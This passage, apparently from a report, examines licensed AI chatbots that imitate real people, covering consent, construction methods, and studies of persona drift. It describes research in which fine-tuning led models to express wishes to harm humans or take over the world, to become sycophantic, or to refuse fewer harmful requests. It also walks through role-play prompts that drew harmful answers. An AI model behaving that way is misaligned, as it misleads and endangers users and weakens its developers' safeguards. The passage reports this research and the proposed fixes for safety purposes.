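Iwasaki assigned respondents at random to one of the last two versions, so the difference between 58% and 3% is good evidence that Catherine's wishes mattered to them. Her parents' consent mattered much less than her own, which counts against the view that heirs can decide on behalf of the dead. But the sample was small, and people might judge a film star's estate differently, since Catherine was neither famous nor selling anything.

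Most people leave no instructions, so the law also needs a default. *The Making of Digital Ghosts* (2025) summarises a proposal by Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska, who would ideally require the person's explicit consent but would accept the next of kin's permission as a minimum. They also want the user to agree, which would protect someone in the position of Bommer's wife.

A stricter default would presume against a replica whenever the person had said nothing. Iwasaki's argument for it starts from the effort of recording a wish. Let *b* be how much a person would value being recreated, which can be negative, and let *e* be the effort of putting their wishes in writing, measured on the same scale. If the law forbids replicas without consent, only people with *b* greater than *e* will bother to consent. If it allows replicas unless the person objected, only people with *b* below −*e* will bother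 to object. Everyone in between stays silent, so the default determines whether they can be recreated.

In the survey, 59% of respondents would not agree to being recreated after death and 28% would. If the law allowed recreation unless the person had objected in writing, 590 out of every 1,000 people would need to write an objection. If it required written consent, only 280 would need to give it. Requiring consent therefore saves effort, and people who leave no instructions are more likely to get the outcome they wanted. This calculation gives less weight to mourners, some of whom might value a replica far more than the dead person would have minded it.

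The law review article *A Right to Be Left Dead* supports a right against unauthorised reanimation but would keep it narrow and let critical interests of the living override it. That limit matters because the dead should not be able to block biographies of themselves. Critics and relatives can dispute a particular scene in a biographical film because its script is finished, but an interactive replica generates new statements in the dead person's name, in private conversations that nobody else may ever see.

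The most defensible rule for interactive replicas would probably let the person's recorded wishes decide whether one may exist, and treat silence as refusal. The heirs could supervise or end a permitted replica but could not authorise one themselves. This rule would allow Vader if Jones's agreement covered live conversation, but it would not allow Digital Marilyn. Because it would be hard on a grieving partner like Barbeau, it might exempt private griefbots that nobody sells or shares, unless the dead person had objected. It would also need an end date, since a museum that wants visitors to question Abraham Lincoln cannot get his consent. Even a 70-year right would have expired in 1935.

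## How a model is made to speak as a particular person

Once an actress or her heirs have agreed to a persona, a company can build a level 1 assistant with just a voice clone. A level 3 chatbot, which claims to be the actress, also requires a record of what she has said and written.

### From archive to chatbot

Google builds its Portraits, which give advice as a real expert, with the experts themselves. The first draws on the work of the business author Kim Scott and speaks in her voice (Kumar, *Portraits*, 2025). A later Portrait of Scott Galloway, a business school professor, uses an archive of more than 1,200 books, podcasts, blog posts and videos, according to Google. Meta has been training an internal chatbot of Mark Zuckerberg on his mannerisms, tone, public statements and thinking about company strategy. Zuckerberg was helping to test it, The Next Web reported in *Meta is building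 an AI version of Mark Zuckerberg* (2026).

Most developers would start with public interviews. For *InterviewSim*, Li, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues (2026) gathered an average of 11.5 hours of interviews for each of 1,000 public figures. Software and human reviewers checked about 32,000 records for mislabelled people, group discussions and scripted speeches, and kept 73.5%. A language model then marked who was speaking, removed hesitations and divided the text into questions and answers. This makes the text easier to use, but hesitations are part of how some people speak.

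Labelling a remark with the wrong speaker can give the persona somebody else's opinion. Merrill and Srivastava (2025), in *Point of Order*, used software to identify who said what in public Zoom meetings. The software checked one video frame per second, found the highlighted speaker, read the name on the screen and matched it to the transcript. Human checkers identified the same speaker as the software for 98.5% of remarks.

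Private messages show how someone talks outside public appearances, but they also involve other people. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) used 434,085 messages from the lead author's conversations on six platforms between 2013 and 2024. He had written only 39% of them. The archive involved 2,949 other people who had not explicitly agreed to its use, so the researchers removed names and sensitive conversations. A celebrity who licenses her own messages likewise cannot consent on behalf of the friends she exchanged them with.

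The developer then chooses one of the methods discussed below and sends the model's text to a speech model that reads it in the cloned voice. To test the persona, the developer needs material that was not used to build it. Li and colleagues built their personas from the oldest 80% of each person's interviews, then compared the personas' answers with what the person said in the newest 20%.

The persona also needs updating as the person changes. A developer can add a new interview to a searchable store immediately, whereas a fine-tuned model needs more training. Old material can also make the imitation worse. In *Individual Turing Test*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) imitated a volunteer using more than ten years of private messages. The imitation improved as they added older messages, up to about eight years back, then levelled off and got slightly worse. They measured overlap in wording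 for one person, so the point at which older material stops helping may differ for other people.

### What each method stores

| Method | What it stores about the person | Where it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | A short description and a few examples | Exaggerates the listed traits and fills gaps with guesses |
| Retrieval | The person's own words, in a store outside the model | Misses the relevant passage or finds an outdated one, and can sound like a summary |
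| Fine-tuning | Patterns from many examples, spread across the weights | Sounds right but gets facts wrong, and nobody can trace an answer to its source |

A model can speak as a famous person fairly well when given only the person's name. Li and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to speak as each of 100 public figures, with no other information, and it answered 85.9% of multiple-choice questions about them correctly. Adding 1,000 of the person's past answers raised this only to 89.3%. The past answers helped more in open conversation, where one AI judge found that the share of replies contradicting known facts about the person fell from 19.9% to 12.4%. A second, more lenient AI judge found a smaller drop, from 7.1% to 5.7%, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

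Personas of people in film, television and music, which companies have often wanted, generally produced the most contradictions. Roughly 16% to 23% of replies to questions about basic facts, such as a person's roles and background, contained contradictions, compared with under 3.5% for questions about motives and values. The lower rate may not mean the personas were more accurate about values, because a vague answer about values is hard to contradict.

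Li and colleagues also fine-tuned a smaller model on each person's interviews and compared it with the same model given 100 past answers in its prompt. Fine-tuning brought the personality closer to the real person's, but contradictions rose from 13.8% to 16.6%. The researchers concluded that fine-tuning captures how people communicate but not what they know. This is slightly overstated, because the fine-tuned model also did better on the multiple-choice questions (79.0% against 75.4%). It had apparently learned some facts but did not use them reliably in conversation.

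Guo and colleagues found a similar division. Fine-tuning worked better for everyday chat and retrieval for opinions, but combining them worked best overall. When asked about big and small cities, the volunteer chose big ones, while the fine-tuned model's answer was that both had their appeal. After the researchers added a memory of old messages, the model's answer was much closer to the volunteer's, that small cities were too slow.

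### One question, three answers

Suppose Joan Pickering, the invented television actress, now agrees to a chatbot that speaks as her. She spent three years at drama school and often says "for heaven's sake". In 2012 she told a magazine that every young actor should go to drama school. In 2025 she told a podcast that the fees had become absurd and that beginners should join a local theatre company instead. A user asks the chatbot whether to apply to drama school.

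| Method | Possible answer | Documented | Inferred | Made up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt with a short biography | "For heaven's sake, apply! I did three years, and my voice teacher made me cry every week." | Her three years of training | That she recommends drama school | The voice teacher |
| Retrieval | "The fees are absurd now. I would join a local theatre company first, and perhaps take an evening class." | Her view of the fees and the theatre company | The evening class | Nothing |
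| Fine-tuning | "Oh, for heaven's sake, just get on a stage. I learned everything in one winter in Hull." | Her favourite expression | That experience matters more than training | The winter in Hull |

Retrieval gives the best answer here, but only because the search found the podcast. If it had found the magazine, the chatbot would have repeated Pickering's words accurately and given advice she no longer agrees with. The fine-tuned model's answer is the most fun, and it comes close to her current view. Her developer could not tell whether the podcast had influenced it or it was a lucky guess.

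The developer could show a source for each of Pickering's documented opinions, which would help users tell them from the model's additions. Pickering might let the model infer opinions about evening classes but not about politics.

### Can friends tell the difference?

In *IMPersona*, Shi, Jimenez and colleagues (2025) had 114 people chat for three minutes with either someone they knew or a model imitating that person. They mistook the best prompted model for the real person in 25% of conversations, and the best fine-tuned model, which also had a memory of past messages, in 44%. They recognised real people as human only 70.5% of the time. Without the memory, they still mistook the fine-tuned model for the real person in 42% of conversations, so most of its success came from style.

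In the Personal Imitation Game, devised by Wellyanto and colleagues, an interrogator exchanges messages for up to ten minutes with two hidden players, one of whom the interrogator knows and the other an impersonator. They discuss a set problem, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, and the interrogator then guesses which player is the person they know. When all the players were human friends, interrogators were right in 17 of 30 rounds, which is not clearly better than guessing.

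For the AI version, the researchers used a prompt and retrieval, but no fine-tuning, to make Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro imitate the lead author. The prompt contained his personality test results, a description of his writing style and a 2,400-word autobiography. Before each reply, software added to the prompt the 50 passages from his old messages that were closest to the current conversation. The judges came from a group of 20 men who had known him for 2 to 13 years. Nobody told them beforehand that an AI would take part.

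Judges preferred the AI to a friend imitating the author in 7 of 10 rounds, and they preferred the author to the AI in 13 of 20. If they had been guessing, splits at least this uneven would have occurred 34% and 26% of the time, respectively. The study is therefore too small to establish that the author's friends could tell him from the AI.

The judges' comments suggest why the AI lost some rounds. It overdid the author's style, using too many emojis and starting three messages with "Yo bruh" in the same format. It let an insult pass when the real author would have argued. It also made little use of his life story. The author mentioned New Orleans, where he and one of the judges had been to a bachelor party, but the AI did not take up the subject.

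Some of these faults may be easy to fix. The prompt's instruction to stay on topic may have discouraged the model from arguing. *PersonaFactory* (Doan, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026), which rewrote messages in the styles of invented people, found that limiting each message to two stylistic features, such as slang or emojis, reduced exaggeration. Newer models may also do better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google has since retired.

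### Plausible speech and recognisable speech

Merrill and Srivastava fine-tuned three models on the speech of real participants in public meetings: judges and others at an appeals court in Washington, members of a Virginia school board, and councillors in New Zealand. Some training transcripts also had labels for what each remark did, such as proposing a motion. The models then simulated whole meetings.

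The researchers trained software to recognise each participant's speech. For models fine-tuned on labelled transcripts, it accepted 53% to 61% of remarks as the intended person's, compared with 26% to 38% for models that had only a prompt. But when other software had to choose among all the participants, it picked the intended person for only 20% to 33% of the fine-tuned models' remarks. Much of the simulated speech was plausible for the intended councillor but not distinctive enough to tell that councillor from a colleague.

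Online workers who compared short real and simulated excerpts picked the real one 45.5% of the time, slightly less often than chance. They were judging whether a conversation sounded human, and presumably did not know the speakers. Fine-tuning also generally made the personas drift less during a meeting.

The results for simulated votes were weaker. In all three models, fine-tuning with labelled transcripts reduced the share of votes that matched what the speaker had just argued, for example from 93% to 74% for Llama. These estimates are imprecise, and they measure only whether the simulated person was consistent, not whether the real person would have voted that way.

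### Why a good impression can hide a wrong opinion

People judge identity mainly by style. In the all-human rounds of the Personal Imitation Game, most groups relied on word choice, habits such as typos and emojis, and signs of diligence or sociability. They rarely mentioned values or preferences. The rules also forbade personal questions unrelated to the topic, so an impersonator could win without knowing any of the person's opinions.

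When Guo and colleagues gave strangers a short profile of the volunteer, the strangers often preferred the models' answers to the volunteer's own, while people who had known him for at least three years ranked his real answers first. *Large Language Models can impersonate politicians and other public figures* (Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues, 2024) reports that a cross-section of the British public judged machine-written answers to questions from a televised political debate more authentic than the answers the public figures had actually given.

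A celebrity's fans know her voice and catchphrases well, but few have read her views on a subject such as drama school fees. If the chatbot gets the familiar features right, fans have a reason to trust it on everything else. A cloned voice probably strengthens that trust without making the opinions the chatbot expresses any closer to hers.

### Digital twins and survey answers

Researchers can test whether a model matches a person's opinions, separately from their style, by asking both the same survey questions. They call the model a digital twin, but it has no face or voice and isn't used to sell products, unlike Khaby Lame's. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave a model each participant's answers to more than 500 questions and ran 19 new studies on both the people and their twins.

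They measured accuracy by how close the twin's answer was to the person's. If a person chose 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin chose 6, the twin was one step away out of a possible six, so its accuracy was 1 − 1/6, or 83%. They also measured correlation, which is high when people who gave higher answers than others had twins that did the same.

| What the model had | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
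| Nothing (random answers without a model) | 62.9% | 0.00 |
| No information about the person | 73.4% | 0.08 |
| 14 facts such as age, education and party | 74.6% | 0.15 |
| More than 500 of the person's answers | 74.8% | 0.20 |

The full twins look fairly accurate until one compares them with a model that has no information about the person at all. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, explain why by splitting each answer into two parts:

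person's answer = average answer to the question + person's deviation from the average

Suppose people rate the value of drama school at 60 out of 100 on average, and Pickering rates it at 90. A model that answers 60 for everyone is 70% accurate about her, and more accurate about people nearer the average, without capturing any of the 30-point difference between her opinion and the average.

Ahn and colleagues found that predicting the average answer for everyone beat the twins in all four datasets they examined. In one of them, *Twin-2K-500* (2025), the average scored 75.6%, the twins 72.7% and the people's own earlier answers 81.6%. The comparison slightly favors the average, because calculating it requires other people's answers to the same question.

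Changes of mind did not cause most of the twins' errors. When people answered the same questions about four weeks apart, 61% of the variation in their deviations persisted. Most of this stable part was specific to individual questions, as when someone likes jazz but dislikes coriander. The twins recovered about a tenth of the question-specific part, while the person's own earlier answers recovered 58%.

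In the studies by Peng and colleagues, the twins' answers were too similar to one another before fine-tuning, which spread them out almost as widely as real people's. But fine-tuning also cut the twins' recovery of question-specific opinions by more than half, so each twin was less like the person it represented.

Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, got better results than Peng and colleagues, using a long-running German survey. Their best correlation was 0.59 and their best accuracy was 78.8%. Giving the model people's raw past answers worked better than giving it a written summary of them. Their twins answered withheld questions from the same survey, whereas Peng and colleagues designed new studies, which may explain much of the difference. Ahn and colleagues likewise found that twins recovered far more of people's individual opinions on policy questions than on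 other subjects.

These studies involved ordinary survey respondents, and a celebrity may have left a longer record than they did. Still, the results suggest that Pickering's chatbot would be most reliable on subjects close to those she has already discussed. Interviews about acting, for example, would be a poor guide to her views on nuclear power.

### What a licence for voice alone leaves out

Before she agreed to the chatbot, Pickering had licensed only her voice. That licence gave the company none of the interviews or private material it would need to represent her opinions. Because no persona was planned, it also gave her no role in testing one or telling the company when she had changed her mind.

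But the company could make a crude imitation without her help. A line in the system prompt could be enough, or a user's request, as with John Cena's voice on Meta AI. The assistant would probably make more mistakes about her than about Cena. When Li and colleagues extended their tests from 100 people with long records to all 1,000, contradictions increased by roughly 27% to 40%.

If the assistant spoke as Pickering, listeners would hear her real voice giving opinions that a model had inferred or made up. Her voice-only contract should therefore forbid this, even when a user asks for it. If the licensee later wants her opinions as well, it should negotiate for her archive, her corrections and her time.

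## Whether playing a real person makes the model's identity less stable

A company that builds a chatbot of an actress needs it to keep sounding like her through a long conversation, because that is what fans came for. It also needs the chatbot to behave as carefully as the default assistant would, and a model can do either without the other.

Suppose a fan has chatted for an hour with a chatbot that speaks as Joan Pickering, the invented television actress, and then asks it to help him find the home address of an actor who was rude to him.

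| | The model keeps the Assistant's values | The model loses them |
|---|---|---|
| It stays in character | "For heaven's sake, leave the poor man alone." | It explains in Pickering's manner how to search property records |
| It leaves the character | It declines in the default assistant's usual tone | It explains how to search property records, and no longer sounds like her |

Pickering would probably object most to a harmful answer given in her own manner, because the fan would associate it with her. Researchers use the term persona drift both when a model playing Pickering slides back towards the Assistant and when the Assistant starts to behave like somebody else.

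### Training examples as evidence about the speaker

According to the persona selection model, pre-training teaches a language model many characters, and later training refines one of them, the Assistant. Marks and colleagues treat each later training example as evidence about what sort of character is speaking, so training on a reply makes the Assistant more like a character who would give it.

A simple calculation illustrates the idea. Suppose the model starts with a 90% expectation that the speaker is careful and a 10% expectation that she is careless. Pickering's transcripts include a joke about taking sleeping pills with wine, which a careless speaker is five times as likely to make:

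odds of a careless speaker afterwards = odds before × 5

The odds rise from 1:9 to 5:9, a probability of 36%. A second such joke raises them to 25:9, or 74%. These numbers are invented, and Marks and colleagues think it is somewhat too strong to say that fine-tuning only updates such expectations. But the calculation shows how a few jokes could affect answers on subjects that weren't in the jokes.

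The theory therefore predicts that a model trained to be a named person may acquire traits that nobody licensed, including some from the transcripts. Marks and colleagues mention a model that learned archaic names for birds and then stated that the United States had 38 states, as if it were living in the nineteenth century. Similarly, a model trained on a performer's best interviews, if they date from 1975, might give medical advice from that year.

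Other traits could come from what the model has read about the person. Berglund and colleagues trained a model on statements that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German, although it had never seen an example of Pangolin doing so. A model trained to be Pickering would likewise draw on her press coverage. If a newspaper once claimed that she bullied her dresser, the model might become a little more of a bully, whether or not the story was true.

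### Insecure code and a change of framing

The best-known evidence for this kind of spread comes from Betley and colleagues, who trained a model to answer simple programming requests with code that contained security holes. The model then expressed a desire to harm humans or take over the world in conversations unrelated to programming. Marks and colleagues explain that someone who inserts security holes into a stranger's code is probably malicious, so the training made a malicious character more likely.

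Other researchers trained a model on the same insecure code but changed the users' messages to ask for it explicitly. The model did not become broadly malicious, because writing insecure code on request is evidence only that it follows instructions. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches acting rather than bullying.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) supports this explanation with evidence from GPT-4o's internal features. After training of this kind, a feature that also responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text became more active. Strengthening the feature made the model behave worse, and suppressing it made the model behave better. The training had apparently drawn on a type of character the model had already learned.

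A developer could apply the change of framing to Pickering by beginning every training example with an instruction to play her. A cutting reply would then be evidence of a good performance rather than of an unkind speaker. The experiments with insecure code did not involve real people, so a developer would still have to test whether the framing works as well for a personality as for a programming task.

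### How far a trained trait spreads

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five open models on unsafe answers about medicine or extreme sports. They then counted unsafe answers on other subjects, such as cooking and DIY. In separate tests they trained the models to be sycophantic, which means agreeing with and flattering the user too much. The more often a model showed the trait on the subject it had trained on, the more often it showed it elsewhere, and most of the models followed roughly the same line:

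z(other subject) ≈ α + β × z(trained subject)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. The intercept α and slope β come from the data, and a steeper slope means further increases in the trait carry over more strongly. For unsafe advice that spread from medicine to DIY, the slope was 0.63 when the researchers trained only the model's first three layers, or processing stages, and 0.37 when they trained only the last three. If half the answers on both subjects were unsafe and the medical rate then rose to 84%, the DIY rate would rise to 74% with the steeper slope and 64% with the shallower one.

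Training only the last layers might therefore let a developer teach Pickering's manner with fewer side effects. Sycophancy, however, spread almost one for one whichever layers the researchers trained. A developer will naturally want a chatbot that plays an actress to be gracious to her fans, but the same training could make it agree with a fan who wants to stop taking his medication.

*Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that models fine-tuned to be evil, sycophantic or prone to making things up in one subject showed the same trait in answers about health, careers and car maintenance. Sycophancy and making things up carried over more strongly than evil, and a licensed persona is also much more likely to flatter or invent than to be evil.

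### Doubts about the persona selection model

Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how completely their theory explains an assistant's behaviour. One possibility is that the language model has aims of its own and merely performs the Assistant. Another is that it works like an engine that runs characters, and all aims belong to the characters.

They also describe an intermediate possibility, in which training creates a simple mechanism for choosing between characters. A company that trains a model to keep people chatting might get one that switches characters until the user responds, even though none of the characters has that goal. A Pickering chatbot trained this way could start flirting with some fans, and reading her interview transcripts beforehand would not reveal the problem.

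In one experiment, the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was tossing a coin. Heads meant a probability problem about dice, and tails meant a program for poisoning a city's water supply. The model completed the message with heads 88% of the time and tails 1% of the time. Across a wider set of these messages, the version of the model that had only been pre-trained showed no consistent preference.

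In this test the model was writing the user's words, so the Assistant's preferences apparently affected more than its own lines. If they also affected Pickering's lines, she would show some of the Assistant's caution. Marks and colleagues consider several other explanations and do not think the result settles how complete their theory is. They also say that much heavier training after pre-training could make the theory less accurate, although they had not noticed this in 2025.

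### The Assistant Axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) developed a way to measure how far a model has moved from its default character, the Assistant. They used the open models Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. A model internally represents the text it processes as long lists of numbers, called activations. The researchers looked for a direction in these numbers that separates the Assistant from other characters.

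They had each model play 275 roles, such as a consultant, a bard and a ghost. Each role had five system prompts and the same 240 questions, which produced 1,200 replies. Another AI checked whether the model had really taken on the role. The researchers averaged the activations from the successful replies for each role, did the same for the model's ordinary replies, and subtracted:

Assistant Axis = average for the default Assistant − average across the fully played roles

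The position of any later reply along this direction indicates how much the model is behaving like the Assistant. Evaluators and consultants were close to the Assistant, while bards and ghosts were far from it. In Qwen, "actor" was among the five roles furthest from the Assistant end of the main dimension on which roles differed. This is a mild reason for caution about chatbots based on performers, but a model playing a generic actor may behave quite differently from one playing a particular actor who speaks sensibly in interviews.

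Lu and colleagues studied drift by having other AI systems play users in 100 conversations on each of four subjects. Each conversation had up to 15 turns. The models stayed close to the Assistant when they helped with coding or writing, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical discussions about AI. The messages that moved them furthest included confessions of distress, demands that the model describe its own experience, and requests to write in a particular voice.

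Fans would probably send a celebrity chatbot many messages like these. But the latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, so a model that has moved away may come back when the fan asks for, say, a recipe.

Lu and colleagues asked models to play a role and answer a harmless question, then asked them something harmful, such as how to carry out a ransomware attack. Distance from the default Assistant persona was moderately correlated with harmful answers (0.39 to 0.52), and models that had stayed near the Assistant rarely gave them. But the angel and demon roles were about equally far from the Assistant, and models playing the demon gave more harmful answers. The risk from a licensed persona should therefore depend on whose persona it is and how the model understands that person, as well as on its distance from the Assistant.

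### Limiting the drift

Lu and colleagues also tried to prevent drift by setting a minimum position on the axis, a method they call activation capping:

new activations = old activations − v × min(p − τ, 0)

Here *v* is the unit vector along the axis, *p* is the model's current position on it, and τ is the minimum. If the minimum is 5, the formula moves a model that has drifted to 3 two units back towards the Assistant and leaves a model at 7 unchanged. The researchers set the minimum at roughly the Assistant's average position and applied it to several layers at once.

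The tests of capping used Qwen and Llama, with 1,100 prompts that told the model to play someone willing to give harmful answers. Capping cut the rate of harmful answers by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Without capping, such prompts had succeeded 65% to 89% of the time across the three models. A 60% reduction from an 80% success rate would still leave a rate of 32%.

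Capping may be awkward for a company that sells licensed personas, because it pulls the model towards the Assistant and could make Pickering sound like a polite consultant using her catchphrases. The ability tests did not measure how well the capped models played harmless roles. A developer could set a lower minimum to suit Pickering, but would first have to establish that the model behaves well at that level.

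### What remains of the Assistant in a role

A model that plays a character may still keep much of the Assistant persona. Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues examined this in *Many Are My Names* (August 2026) using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into thousands of features, many of which correspond to a recognisable idea or habit. To find out what a feature did, they strengthened or suppressed it and compared the model's replies.

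The study used a small model, Gemma 3 4B, in three settings. The model answered as the default Assistant, wrote stories about characters, or played one of four roles: a janitor in a CD shop, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog called Poppy. Each role's prompt only stated who the model was.

The roles kept many of the Assistant's features. One that makes the model validate the user's feelings was active in at least 99.5% of samples for every role, including the dog. Another, connected with being an artificial system or a language model, was active in 47% to 99% of samples, depending on the role. Characters in stories almost entirely lacked such features. The researchers concluded that a role adds to the Assistant without replacing it.

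They also found features that distinguish detached answers from immersed performance, which they call Immersive Simulation Mode. One of these features was active in every story and in at least 97% of samples for three of the roles, but in 45% of samples for the English teacher, whose manner was closest to the Assistant's. It was active in 4.3% of ordinary Assistant replies, rising to 16% when users expressed anger and 23% when they expressed stress. In those cases, the Assistant sometimes answered theatrically, with stage directions. In longer conversations, Gemma entered this mode immediately, while Llama 3.1 8B entered it gradually.

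These results are reassuring for a company that builds Pickering with a system prompt, since the model would probably keep the Assistant's habits while playing her. They are less informative about a fine-tuned Pickering, because Danilov and colleagues did not train their models on any of the roles. All the models in both studies are also much less capable than the best ones available in late 2026, which may stay in a role more reliably or keep the Assistant's values more firmly.

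### Evidence that fine-tuning makes a persona steadier

Fine-tuning may help a model stay in character. Merrill and Srivastava trained models on the speech of real judges, school board members and councillors, then used software to guess who had made each remark in simulated meetings. They measured drift by subtracting the share of remarks matched to the intended speaker in the first tenth of a meeting from the share in the last tenth, so a fall from 30% to 20% would be a drift of −0.10.

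Accuracy drifted in either direction by an average of 0.128 for models with only a prompt and 0.080 for fine-tuned models. Fine-tuning reduced the drift in 12 of 18 comparisons. If fine-tuning had no effect and the comparisons were independent, a result at least this good would occur by chance about 12% of the time.

The reduction in average drift also came entirely from four of the 18 comparisons, all based on the appeals court, the smallest of the three datasets, with ten transcripts. In the other 14, average drift rose slightly, from about 0.06 to 0.07. A second measure, which tested whether a remark was plausible for the speaker, gave mixed results.

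Some of the remaining drift was harmless or even welcome. The fine-tuned models often became easier to recognise as a meeting went on, perhaps because their training examples included earlier dialogue, which the start of a meeting lacks. When Merrill and Srivastava removed the system prompt, software rated 29% to 34% of the fine-tuned models' remarks as plausible for the intended person, compared with 8% to 9% for the models without fine-tuning. Training had stored part of the persona in the weights, so that part could not be lost from the context during a long conversation.

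In *EduPersona*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2025) also found a benefit. They fine-tuned three models to play school students with ten personality types, such as a very outgoing student, and long-term consistency improved by an average of 14.9%. These were types, not named people, but keeping up one real person's manner may require a similar ability.

A model given a persona only through a prompt can lose part of it over time, which is not always bad. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) found that models with an assigned persona were at first more likely than models without one to comply with harmful requests, and also more likely to refuse harmless ones. As the conversations went on, they refused more of the harmful requests and behaved more like models without a persona. In conversations about the persona itself, however, they also refused more harmless requests.

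### How a persona can be steadier and further from the default

On a hypothetical scale, the default Assistant is at 10 and a completely convincing Pickering is at 4. A company builds one version of her with a prompt and another with fine-tuning.

| Version | Position at the start | Position after an hour | Drift | Final distance from the Assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 5 | 8 | 3 | 2 |
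| Fine-tuning | 4 | 4 | 0 | 6 |

The fine-tuned version is steadier and further from the Assistant. A fan would prefer it, because the prompted version has turned into an assistant that keeps little of the person's character beyond an occasional "for heaven's sake". A safety researcher might prefer the prompted version because it is closer to the Assistant.

Fine-tuning can therefore reduce drift from Pickering while weakening the Assistant, so Merrill and Srivastava's results do not contradict the persona selection model. They measured whether the models still sounded like the right person, but did not test whether the models would refuse a harmful request. The angel and the demon show that the distance in the last column is not enough to determine this either. Before Pickering's representatives approve a chatbot, they should make harmful requests at the start of a conversation and an hour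 into it, and check the content of the answers separately from their style.

### What role-play training does to refusals

The most direct evidence on values comes from Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of Your Po!*. They fine-tuned 95 copies of Llama 3 8B, each to play a different role. The original model refused 98.5% of a set of harmful requests, while the fine-tuned copies refused 74.8% on average.

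The share of harmful requests refused varied widely by role. The copy that played Freddy Krueger, the murderer in the *Nightmare on Elm Street* films, refused only 23.5%, and the copy that played Gaston, the villain of *Beauty and the Beast*, refused 44.7%. The copy that played the physicist Stephen Hawking, a real person, refused 88.9%. The original model refused 91% to 98%, depending on the set of requests.

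Some of this decline may have nothing to do with role-play. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* cites earlier work in which fine-tuning on harmless examples also weakened refusals, and Zhao and colleagues did not report a comparison copy trained on the same amount of ordinary conversation. The Hawking copy fell by somewhere between 2.5 and 9.6 points, and most of that could be a side effect of fine-tuning. But that side effect would not explain why the Krueger copy did so much worse, so the character evidently matters too.

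The model trained to play Hawking is the closest there is to a test of a licensed persona, but its training examples came from a general role-play dataset, not from an archive supplied by his estate. Studies that fine-tuned models on individuals' own interviews and messages mostly measured resemblance and knowledge. No published study appears to have trained a model on one real person's own words and also tested how safely it behaved. The claim that a licensed persona weakens the Assistant's values is therefore inferred from the Hawking model and from models trained on fictional villains, bad medical advice and insecure code.

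The inference is reasonable, but it does not imply a large effect for every celebrity. Zhao and colleagues found that the safest training examples for Hawking were also the most typical of him, so a better imitation of him could be safer. Results for an insult comedian might be closer to those for Gaston.

Training a model to be warm and supportive may also make it more likely to comply with harmful requests. In *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cheung and Yang (2026) fine-tuned four models on several sets of supportive conversations. After Qwen 2.5 7B was trained on one widely used set, 75% of attempts to get harmful answers from it succeeded, up from 40%. The rate rose in three of the four models.

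Developers can reduce these effects by changing the training:

- **Protecting risky examples:** Zhao and colleagues compared how strongly each example fitted a prompt describing the role and a prompt encouraging unsafe answers. Where the unsafe prompt fitted better, they kept the model's behaviour close to the original. Across ten roles, this raised Llama's average refusal rate from 73% to 87% without making the imitation worse. The original model had refused 95%.
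- **Adding difficult users:** Cheung and Yang rewrote conversations so that the users were blunt and sceptical and the assistant stayed warm but calmed things down. All four models became safer than they had been before fine-tuning, and also warmer.

For Pickering, the second method would mean writing scenes in which she is kind but firm with a rude fan. Since she never had those conversations, she should approve the scripts, which would at least let her decide how she says no.

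### Why a voice-only licence is different

A company can give its default assistant Pickering's voice without changing the language model, if a separate speech model reads the text aloud. The company does not train the language model on her transcripts, so they cannot change the Assistant's character. Any drift would have the same causes as it does with the standard voice.

A familiar voice may change what users say, which is one of those causes. Someone who hears an actress they have loved for years may confide in the assistant or ask about the actress's life, which they would be less likely to do with a standard voice. In tests by Lu and colleagues, emotional confessions were among the messages that moved models furthest from the Assistant persona. The assistant may also answer personal questions as if it were the performer, as Meta AI did when using John Cena's voice.

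Some systems use one model to produce both the words and the speech. The developer of such a system should ask the assistant the same questions in each voice to check that selecting the licensed voice does not change the wording. To find out whether the voice changes how users talk to the assistant, the developer would have to assign voices to people at random and compare their conversations. Simulated users that only type could not be used for this comparison because they would not hear the voice.

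## Whether the persona says that it is an AI

A chatbot licensed to use Joan Pickering's likeness could mislead a fan by claiming to be human, by claiming to be Pickering, or by giving an opinion that Pickering doesn't hold. AI identity disclosure, in which a model acknowledges that it is an AI, fully corrects only the claim to be human.

| False statement | What the fan might do if he believes it | What would correct it |
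|---|---|---|
| "I am human" | Confide in it as he would in a friend | "I am an AI" |
| "I am Joan Pickering" | Try to meet her, or send her a present | "Joan Pickering is not in this conversation" |
| "Joan Pickering thinks you should skip drama school" | Turn down a place, and tell his friends she advised it | What she has actually said, or an admission that nobody knows |

### When acting becomes deception

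An actor playing Hamlet isn't lying when he says he is the Prince of Denmark, because lying means presenting something as true, and the audience knows he isn't doing that. A fan who opens an app called "Joan Pickering, AI version" and hears the persona say "I trained for three years" is in much the same position as the audience.

But a theatre has a stage and a curtain, which show people when the performance begins and ends, and a voice on the telephone has neither. The fan also wants advice he can use, which theatregoers don't seek from a character in a play. He therefore has to treat some of the chatbot's sentences as true, and he may not be able to tell which. The licence makes this harder because Pickering's agreement to the chatbot gives him some reason to think that she stands behind its answers, which he would not have with an obvious parody.

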